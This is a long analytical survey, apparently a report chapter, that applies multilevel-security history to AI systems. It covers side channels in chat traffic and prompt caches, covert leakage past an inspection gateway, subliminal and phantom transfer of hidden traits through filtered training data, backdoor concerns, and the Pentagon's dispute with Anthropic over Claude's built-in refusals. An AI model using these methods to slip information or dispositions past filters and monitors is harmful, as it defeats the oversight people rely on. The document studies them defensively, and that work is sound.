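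Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for all of a data centre's traffic, so that a foreign inspector could check compliance with an international agreement on AI. The adversary is the data centre's owner, rather than a thief who breaks into a server. The gateway overwrites unused fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The owner could still fake hardware failures and signal by where each answer breaks off. At the normal rate of about 96 failures a day, with at most 13 bits each, this could leak up to about 1,200 bits a day, which is negligible for weights but enough for four encryption keys.

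Operators could remove most of the leak through wording by making honest replays match the original output exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives the same results however requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. If every honest replay matched, the check could reject any mismatch, and an attacker would have no near-ties to exploit.

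### What encrypted traffic reveals

Side channels in AI services mostly expose the customer's secrets, rather than the developer's secrets that replay checks protect. Chat services encrypt their answers but usually send them in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text of each piece, but not its length or when it was sent. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network can record both. A proof of noninterference would cover this leak only if its definition of what Low can see included packet sizes and timing.

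In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to reconstruct plausible versions of answers. Others showed that total response time can reveal, for example, the language of a translation. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could recognise the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeated many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

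The reported score combines the share of target conversations that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100% is perfect. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text puts the threshold at 98%, but only 12 models in its table are above that.) The best classifiers scored between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and the lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

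Someone who monitors a whole network has to find a few target conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting where one conversation in 10,000 is a target. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find at least a fifth of the targets without any false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could still be about 1 in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for every target conversation. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projection should be read cautiously, and they tested only one subject. However, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and an observer who sees many conversations by the same person has more evidence to use.

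They tested three defences, and the main results come from GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked relatively badly:

- Random padding, which adds text of varying length to each piece, lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending five units of text at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. On most other models this removed most of the risk.
- Dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

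McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably reduces the risk below a practical level for now. They began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined or not replied. The published scores predate the fixes.

### Response times and shared caches

Many requests to an AI service begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions. Services save the intermediate calculations for these openings in a cache and reuse them, so the answer starts sooner. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes how a customer who shares a cache with others can tell from the response time whether someone else has recently sent a particular text, and in the worst case can reconstruct what they sent.

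The covert-channel literature of the 1990s also traced many leaks to efficient sharing, and the remedies have the same drawbacks. A separate cache for each customer protects customers from one another. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that such a cache can still reveal something about the model's architecture, which the provider may regard as a trade secret, and that only switching the cache off prevents this too. *Mirage* (2026) points out that separate caches also prevent the service from reusing work on text that many customers have in common. Artificial delays hide the timing difference completely only if the service makes every fast answer wait about as long as the slowest uncached ones, and customers then gain nothing from the cache.

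### Traits that pass through filtered data

Information can also leave a model in data that another model later trains on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

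Later work has found many conditions under which subliminal learning fails. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found transfer when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra numbers added to the student's weights, but not when they adjusted all of the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its replies with the system prompt used in training and 13% without one. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of one training method.

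Nief and colleagues had found that the effect peaked at a middling adapter size. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this finding by tuning the learning rate separately for each size, after which the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights adjusted. Adjusting all the weights is still not a dependable defence, because the trait transfers anyway given orders of magnitude more data. Standard techniques for keeping a model close to its original state made the transfer stronger.

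Cloud and colleagues had also found that the teacher and the student needed to start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when the two started from different models, but it was much weaker. They trained many students with different settings and compared each with students of an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

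Transfer between model families is easier through ordinary prose. In a variant called *phantom transfer*, the teacher answers everyday questions, and a filter removes any answer that mentions the teacher's preference. The filter includes a model that is told the preference and looks for subtle signs of it. The preference still reaches students from other families, and *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that none of the defences in the original study could reliably detect it in the data. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and models often found traces of it by reading the data. This suggests that the filters missed ordinary meaning in the text, which would explain why the student's family matters less.

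### What a guard that reads content can miss

A *guard* is a device or program that inspects and limits what passes between networks of different levels. Guards usually filter messages by their content. Glukhov and colleagues argued that no such filter can be fully reliable, but their argument assumed that a user and a model share a code. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model without anyone designing a code. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with paraphrases checked by a strict filter for faithfulness to the original text. Training on them raised a student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal by up to 19 percentage points. The rise was nearly as large when the text contradicted the preference.

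The paper recommends tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. The label rules of Denning and Biba lead to the same advice, because under them a text's label depends on its sources. Under Biba's rules, a developer should not train a trusted model on text from an untrustworthy one, even if the text has passed a content filter. Following this strictly would be expensive, because developers now use models to write and select much of their training data.

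Testing the student afterwards can also mislead. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for their favourite animal, answered "Qwen", their own name, but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

Some statistical checks may catch signals that a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. In one family of small models, these kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A guard might detect this kind of signal by comparing the frequencies in a whole batch with those from an unbiased model, even though no single sequence looks odd. In a second family, the random numbers kept only 5% to 36% of the effect, so most of the signal must come from something other than the frequencies.

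Subliminal learning is a very slow way to steal secrets. The experiments used thousands of sequences to convey a preference for one animal out of 16, which is four bits. It also affects only models that train on the data. The danger to integrity is greater than the danger to secrecy, because a single changed disposition can influence everything a model does. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

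### Laboratory rates and a real adversary

The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any attacker, as long as its assumptions hold. The 97% figure comes from tests of particular attacks, so a better classifier could raise it and the noise of a real network could lower it.

The assumptions behind the upper limit are hard to meet in a working service. Rinberg and colleagues assume there are no side channels, but an attacker inside a server could vary the timing of its answers, and *Whisper Leak* shows how much an outsider can read from timing and size. The limit also depends on the amount of honest error, because more error gives an attacker more near-ties to use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran their models on one request at a time, with short prompts, whereas a commercial service handles many requests at once. GPT-4o mini, running on OpenAI's busy servers, diverged from itself about 25 times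 as often as Llama did on a lightly loaded machine.

An attacker can also write prompts designed to produce near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues took their prompts from a collection of real conversations, and they leave open how many near-ties such an attacker could produce. They did not test speculative decoding either, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check. With some versions of it, the replay would have to accept more units.

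Operators can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues advise calibrating the test separately for each service, and again after any change to the software or the kinds of questions customers ask. Calibration has to happen while the server is known to be honest, because if an attacker already controls it, the test will treat the attacker's leak as normal error.

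## The record of systems built and accredited to these rules

Between about 1980 and 2005 the US Defense Department spent several billion dollars on research into multilevel security. Manufacturers built systems to fit the theory, government evaluators graded them, and military staff tried to work with them. Their experience shows things a laboratory test can't, such as what the rules cost over decades and whether people put up with them.

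### The Orange Book's classes

The Air Force first planned to commission secure systems to its own specifications. In the late 1970s, the Defense Department decided instead to grade the security of ordinary commercial products, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The Orange Book, first published in 1983, set out the grades. The table condenses the summary of these grades in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) and gives Lipner's count of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

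| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that fail the other classes) | not counted |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal policy model, label rules for every part of the system, a search for covert channels | 6 |
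| B3 | A trusted computing base small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a formally verified design | 4 |

Class A1 differed from B3 only in the evidence developers had to supply. They had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the trusted computing base, and use an approved proof tool to help show that the two were consistent. They also had to control every change to the system throughout its life and ensure that each site received an exact copy of the approved version.

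A1 required a verified design but no proof about the program itself. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, record a dispute over this omission. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called it a travesty of mathematical proof, because verifying a design proves nothing about a program that may not follow it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI answered that proofs about code are worthless if the specification is wrong, and that manufacturers change their systems faster than anyone can verify them from top to bottom.

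Proofs about code were also slow. Specialists using one of the best tools of the early 1980s verified two to six lines a day. Digital Equipment later wrote an almost 50,000-statement secure kernel, the core that enforces the policy. At that rate, proving all of it would have taken one person roughly 35 to 100 years.

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to reach A1, in the mid-1980s. It descended from Multics, handled messages at several levels, and could keep up to 32 compartments apart. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside the kernel had another 10,000 or so. The proof tools could not process the whole specification, so the verifiers did much of the analysis by hand.

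Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMP systems and never broke even. Before it moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The company dropped the formal proofs, and the successor received only a B3 rating, according to Ross Anderson's *Multilevel Security* (2007).

### A market that never came

The evaluators had expected manufacturers to pass quickly through the lower classes. Some called B1 "training wheels" for the more serious systems above it. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were for B2 or higher. In 1987 the government made C2, which has no labels, the requirement for agencies that handled national security information.

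MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. An evaluation could take years, so a highly rated product was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. Government buyers asked for strong security, then waived the requirement and bought something cheaper. Low sales raised the price of each unit further. Blacker, a set of encryption devices for the military data network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment conceived its secure kernel in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow for its price, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. The company cancelled the kernel in 1990.

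Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, so he knew the market well but also had a decision to defend. He concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it led researchers and manufacturers to work on features that customers did not want. He also says that when outsiders began hunting for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than the others. Most of those evaluated products had undergone only less demanding evaluations, so this is poor evidence about systems like SCOMP.

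### How many levels one machine could span

Even a highly rated system might have flaws, so the government limited the gap between a machine's most secret data and its least trusted user. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) turned the gap into a number:

risk index = rating of the most secret data − rating of the least-cleared user

User ratings included 0 for no clearance, 2 for Confidential and 3 for Secret. Data without compartments was rated 0 for Unclassified, 2 for Confidential, 3 for Secret and 5 for Top Secret, and compartments raised the rating. The index then determined the minimum class.

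| Least-cleared user | Most secret data | Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Top Secret | 2 | B2 | B2 |
| Confidential | Top Secret | 3 | B3 | B2 |
| None | Secret | 3 | B3 | B2 |
| None | Top Secret | 5 | No class is enough | No class is enough |

An environment counted as closed if the people who wrote the applications had suitable clearances and the operators could keep malicious code out before and during use. Any other environment was open. An AI model trained on the public web falls under the open category, because people without clearances wrote its training data.

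If a government rated a model's weights Top Secret and let the public query the model, the service would fall in the table's last row. The guidance described such a system as beyond the technology of 1985 and called for physical, personnel or administrative protection as well. These ratings were official judgements, though, and were not based on measurement. Top Secret is two points above Secret because its definition refers to "exceptionally grave" damage, while Secret's refers to "serious" damage.

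### Two approved systems joined together

Approved systems can break the span limit when connected to each other. The government's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* gives an example of this *cascade problem*. System A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. A link carries Secret data between them.

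By the 1985 table, A has a risk index of 2 and needs class B2, while B has an index of 1 and needs only B1. But hostile software in A could relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it over the link, and hostile software in B could then relabel it as Confidential. The network could therefore expose Top Secret data to users cleared only for Confidential. A single machine with that range of data and users would have an index of 3 and need class B3. Each system stays within its own limit and the link carries only what both may hold, so neither system's approving official would see anything wrong. The network is less secure than its parts, like the encryption device that leaked once someone connected two of its sockets.

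*The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) gives a quick test for networks without compartments. No cascade is possible if, for every pair of systems, the two ranges of levels either do not overlap or one contains the other. A and B fail the test because their ranges overlap only at Secret. A network can fail the test without having a cascading problem, since the test ignores which systems are connected. The remedies include removing a link, raising one of the systems to B3 and controlling what software people may install.

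An attacker has to defeat both systems, which ought to be harder than defeating one. Millen reports an argument by a researcher named Lee that two B2 systems in a row may resist an attack about as well as one B3 system, if their flaws are independent. Independence is hard to show, and it is unlikely if both systems run the same operating system. Millen's own analysis assumes the worst case, that a chain is only as hard to defeat as its strongest member. Copies of one AI model also share their flaws. If one copy wrote reports and another reviewed them for release, an input that misled the writer might well mislead the reviewer too.

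The guideline describes a related problem in which an official may approve a weak system because the work is urgent, exposing everyone connected to that system to a risk they did not accept.

### What went wrong in daily use

Multilevel systems were expensive partly because manufacturers built them in small numbers, with elaborate testing and documentation. Customers had to rewrite or heavily modify many of their applications. The administrative tools were so unusual that even experienced Unix administrators needed extra training. Many sites installed a multilevel system but never used its special features.

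The rules also made data more secret than it needed to be, because labels only rose. Label explosion led administrators to exempt so many components from the rules that the trusted computing base came to include database software, window systems and much of the operating system. This made each evaluation more expensive and its result less convincing.

Hidden records caused a different problem. When a High user has assigned missiles to a ship, a Low user may try to book space on it. If the system shows the ship as empty, the Low user may load it or change its destination. If the system refuses the booking, it reveals that something is hidden. The American solution was a cover story, a false Low record showing, for example, engine spares bound for Cyprus. The Low user may then try to add a crate for Cyprus. The British preferred the system to answer "classified", which is simpler and avoids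 such mistakes, but staff tended to need the highest clearance to get their work done. Designers of an AI assistant that hides files by clearance face the same choice when someone asks about a file they are not cleared to see.

The most basic complaint is that the label rules allow information to move automatically only upwards. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* points out that military information mostly has to move down. Intelligence staff find a target and tell the mission planners, who tell the combat units, who tell the support staff, and each group tends to work at a lower level than the one before. According to Lipner, a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model also proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with military email.

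### The RAF's stores system

The Royal Air Force's Logistics Information Technology System was meant to manage the stores of all 80 RAF bases. The project ran from 1989 to 1999 and cost £500 million. The system had two levels, Restricted for supplies such as jet fuel and boot polish and Secret for special stores such as nuclear bombs. The developers built a separate database for each level and connected them with a one-way device.

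Anderson calls it a classic case of costs rising because the requirements kept changing. One change came after the Cold War, when the government relaxed its classification rules. Almost all of the information that remained Secret, such as operating manuals for bombs that had gone into storage, turned out never to change. To save money, the RAF put this information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

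Anderson does not report that the one-way device leaked or broke down. The £500 million paid for the whole stores system, so the case doesn't show how much the separation alone cost. It is an example of a classification changing faster than the system built around it. AI developers who design an expensive enclosure for a model's weights run a similar risk, because competitors may publish an equally good model within a year or two.

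### Separate networks, guards and one-way devices

As hardware became cheaper, buying a second computer became easier than making one computer safe for two levels. Most government networks now run system high, with separate networks for Secret and Top Secret. The software only has to keep colleagues out of files they don't need, which ordinary commercial products can do. But every user needs full clearance, and all output carries the highest label until a person has reviewed it. A user who bypasses these weaker internal controls can also reach a great deal of data, as Edward Snowden did.

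The remaining multilevel devices mostly sit between networks. Some guards pass messages only from Low to High, and others release information downwards after checking it. One guard handled the plans for American troop movements and examined each record before releasing it. Planners wrote these plans at a high classification level and sent them down as orders when the time came.

A *data diode* lets data flow in one direction only, so the sender cannot tell whether a message arrived. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump allows acknowledgements to return from High to Low, but it buffers messages and randomises the timing of the acknowledgements so that they can carry very little other information.

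### How a system gets approval today

Officials no longer rely on grades for whole operating systems. In 2014 the officials running the American successor to the Orange Book scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and evaluations now test specified features instead. Accreditation is still the most important decision, and it now takes the form of an *authority to operate*.

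NIST's Risk Management Framework has seven steps. The organisation prepares, categorises the system by the harm a failure could do, selects security controls and puts them in place. An assessor checks the controls, an official decides whether to authorise the system, and the organisation then monitors it. A significant change, such as a new operating system or application, can require a new authorisation decision.

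Rooms for compartmented intelligence need their own accreditation, which covers things like walls, locks, alarms and protection against electronic eavesdropping. Laboratories test the guards and diodes between security levels, now called cross-domain solutions, under rules set by an NSA office. Officials must also approve each connection that uses one.

Getting an authority to operate often takes months. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a Software Fast Track, with more automated checks and outside assessments of suppliers. It also announced a new five-phase risk process that emphasises continuous monitoring over periodic paperwork. The Army's Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that companies can submit their code to an Army platform before they bid for a contract. The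 platform tests the code in isolated enclaves and returns a result almost at once. The Army's acting chief information officer wants a company to be able to log in and get a green check mark within minutes.

The Army also plans to use leading AI models to strengthen the testing tools, combine their reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. It says it is not lowering the security requirements. Mitchell gives no figures on how many flaws the tests find or miss. If officials rely on an AI model's summary of the test results, an error in the summary could lead them to approve an unsafe system, so the model would need checking as well.

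### What accreditation presumes

An official accredits a particular version of a system. The NCSC, the government centre that ran the Orange Book evaluations, admitted in the 1990s that it still lacked guidance on applying the criteria to systems that keep evolving. A model's weights are easier to match to an approved version than most software, because they don't change between releases and a checksum can confirm that the file is the approved one. But developers release new models every few months, and retraining can change a model's behaviour on any task, whereas a software patch usually leaves most of the code alone, so test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one. An agency that waited five years for an evaluation, as Blacker's developers did, would be using a badly outdated model.

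An official can avoid much of this by approving the software around the model and treating every model as hostile. The secrecy proof for retrieval filtered by clearance assumes the model is hostile, so an operator could replace one public model with another without redoing the proof. The proof covers who can learn what, but not whether the new model gives good advice.

The Orange Book's classes were for standalone computers, as Schaefer, who worked on it, points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. Such computers have a clear boundary. Approval becomes much harder when systems are connected, as the cascade problem shows, because someone has to know the range of levels on every system in the network. An agent's connections can change from one task to the next. If it can install a tool or call another company's agent, it can create a link that no official has considered. Operators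 can restore the boundary by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools, but the agent can then do less.

Evaluators of systems in the high evaluation classes read the design documents and source code, and the rules for closed environments relied on trusted programmers. A model's weights have no equivalent source code to read. Evaluators can inspect the training program, sample the training data and test the finished model, but none of this rules out hidden behaviour that appears only in some rare situation. A code scanner can check the software that runs a model, but not what the weights will make the model do. Agencies have approved AI products for classified networks anyway, so their officials are accepting this risk or relying on the surrounding controls.

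The Orange Book also largely assumed that hardware was sound. Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, considers this one of the Orange Book's main mistakes, because software cannot be trustworthy if it runs on untrustworthy hardware. Large AI models run on thousands of specialised processors, and all of them would be part of the trusted computing base if they handled data at several security levels.

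### The case for separation and guards

Defenders of the tradition can point out that its simplest parts survived. Military bases have many diodes and switches that connect one keyboard and screen to either a High or a Low computer. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. By informal accounts, the Air Force also made good use of Multics with mandatory controls at its Pentagon data centre, where programmers with Secret clearances shared a machine that held Top Secret data. Neumann, who has worked on such systems since the 1960s, thinks the cost of multilevel security is insurmountable across the open internet, but could be manageable in a closed and shielded environment when compared with the cost of losing the secrets.

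It is harder to show that these devices kept secrets in. Unlike high prices, delays and poor sales, a leak through a covert channel may leave no record, and governments have reason to keep quiet about the leaks they find. MacKenzie and Pottinger noted in 1997 that too much of the history was still classified for a definitive account. A guard with no known failures in 20 years may have missed leaks that nobody noticed, so its long service mainly shows that people could work with it.

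Deliberate attacks are more informative. In 1983 the researcher Fred Cohen took eight hours to write a virus that penetrated a system previously thought to be multilevel secure. Physical inspection can also provide good evidence that a diode is secure, since an inspector can check that there is no return path. Inspecting a guard that judges content establishes much less, because the guard may pass a message whose hidden meaning it cannot detect. A diode would work well for a model that only takes in data and reports to people inside the High network. A model that serves outside customers has to send answers back to Low, so it needs a guard.

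## Observation: AI models on classified networks

An agency with a separate network for each level can use a company's AI model without any channel back to the company. Staff copy the weights up from Low, which the label rules allow, and the answers stay on the network where users ask the questions. The Pentagon has used commercial models in roughly this way, and much of what the public knows about it comes from a lawsuit.

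### Approval for unclassified and for secret data

The Pentagon sorts its cloud networks into "impact levels". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), level 6 holds data classified up to Secret, and level 7 holds highly restricted data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "level 7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

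GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service, opened in December 2025 at level 5 with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined it on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials want to extend the service to levels 6 and 7, but approval at level 5 does not allow anyone to give secret data to a model.

*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reports that 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official reported being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email, and said that 20 minutes' work with a commercial model at home took four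 hours on government systems. The press release may count much simpler things as agents than the official had in mind. A cautious accreditor would probably want the limits the official complained about, since an agent with access to email can both read planted text and send data out.

Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified systems, where its Claude models worked inside Maven, a set of military software tools from Palantir. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for levels 6 and 7: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some of these companies mainly supply computing infrastructure.

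Breaking Defense describes the eight companies' AI as now approved for these networks. The War Department promised only that the companies would provide resources to deploy their products there. Some companies were still negotiating contracts, and the announcement gave no availability dates for any model. An agreement with a company is therefore weak evidence that officials have accredited a system running one of its models.

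### What the public record shows about testing

The fullest public account of testing is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the department. The account draws on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the department test its security and evaluate it independently. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with human behaviour and with baselines for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation and only responds to feedback and requests.

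This describes a procedure, but not how demanding the tests were or what they found. Such tests are good evidence of whether a model can do a job, but much weaker evidence that it has no hidden behaviour.

The same order records two other approvals. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which let the company support classified projects. This clearance was a judgement about the company rather than the model. In June 2025 Claude received certification for levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified data, but this did not cover classified data.

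Less is publicly known about the eight companies in the May agreements. The War Department's announcement did not mention security testing. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil, but that approval was for unclassified work.

### Moving classified work off Anthropic's models

The department began removing Claude after a dispute over how it could use the model. A memorandum of March 5, 2026, gave the department's components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove it. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. The Maven work had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to move by the end of September.

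Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. He said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had pressed for the change, and his opinions concern the models' usefulness, not their security.

Six months is very short compared with the five-year evaluations of the Orange Book period. That speed would be reasonable if officials had approved the software around the model and treated every model as hostile, but more worrying if the approvals depended on how well evaluators understood each model. The public record does not show which is closer to the truth.

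### Reading secrets and training on them

When a model reads a secret file, the file becomes part of the input to one conversation, and the weights do not change. Once the operator deletes the conversation and any saved notes, the model retains nothing from the file. Training on the file changes the weights, so they take on the file's classification label, and every later user is querying a model that may have retained some of its contents.

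Companies already charge to filter what a model may read. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of them that help defense and intelligence agencies use commercial models without exposing the wrong information. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of these companies, Ask Sage, put the market at about $2 billion.

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan as described by one unnamed defense official. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the appropriate clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well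 models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

The original article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warns that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was less concerned about a leak to the public, because the trained models would be for military use only. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that his main worry was that people across the department would share one model and some would get information above their clearance. The agency that trained one model on two compartments had the same problem. An accredited data centre does not solve it, because the building keeps outsiders away from the training data, and the leak Mehta describes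 would happen later, among authorised users.

Owning the data also does not settle who controls the model trained on it. The trained weights would combine the company's work with the government's secrets, and nobody could separate them. Under the label rules, the company could not move its improved model back to its own unclassified systems, or even examine it without cleared staff.

The plan's progress since March is hard to follow. The May agreements cover deploying models, and the announcement does not mention training on classified data. In September Vincent described the new models on GenAI.mil as "military-tuned", but GenAI.mil is an unclassified service and the phrase does not specify what data the companies used. The description is therefore not evidence that the plan has gone ahead.

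### A vendor's influence over its model

A dispute over contract terms led to Claude's removal. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing in part that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

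Michael made the security case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. He also argued that the model was a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The concern about backdoors resembles James Anderson's 1972 warning about trap doors.

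The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about deployed models address the first two fears fairly well. Anthropic gives the model to the department or a contractor and afterwards cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The weights do not change by themselves, and a new version must be tested before it completely replaces the old one. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contractual promise, with no technical means of enforcement.

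A backdoor from training would survive all of this, because Anthropic would have put it there before delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. It argued that Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust the company, given its hostile statements in the press. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument on August 27. The law concerns adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning that. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also observed that many defense suppliers could add unwanted functions to an update undetected.

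A second case reached the opposite result. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that the department had also designated it under another statute, so both rulings can stand. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth should have tried something less drastic first. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrases the lawyer as saying that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it.

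The appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current operation overseas. The court concluded that weighing such risks was for the President and the Secretary.

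Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By contrast, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

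On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings for the executive.

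The two courts largely considered different kinds of influence. Lin concentrated on sabotage and found neither remote access nor any sign of bad intent, while the appeals court concentrated on refusals, which Anthropic had openly trained into the model. A refusal makes the system unavailable when someone needs it but leaks nothing, and the secrecy rules of multilevel security were never meant to prevent that kind of failure.

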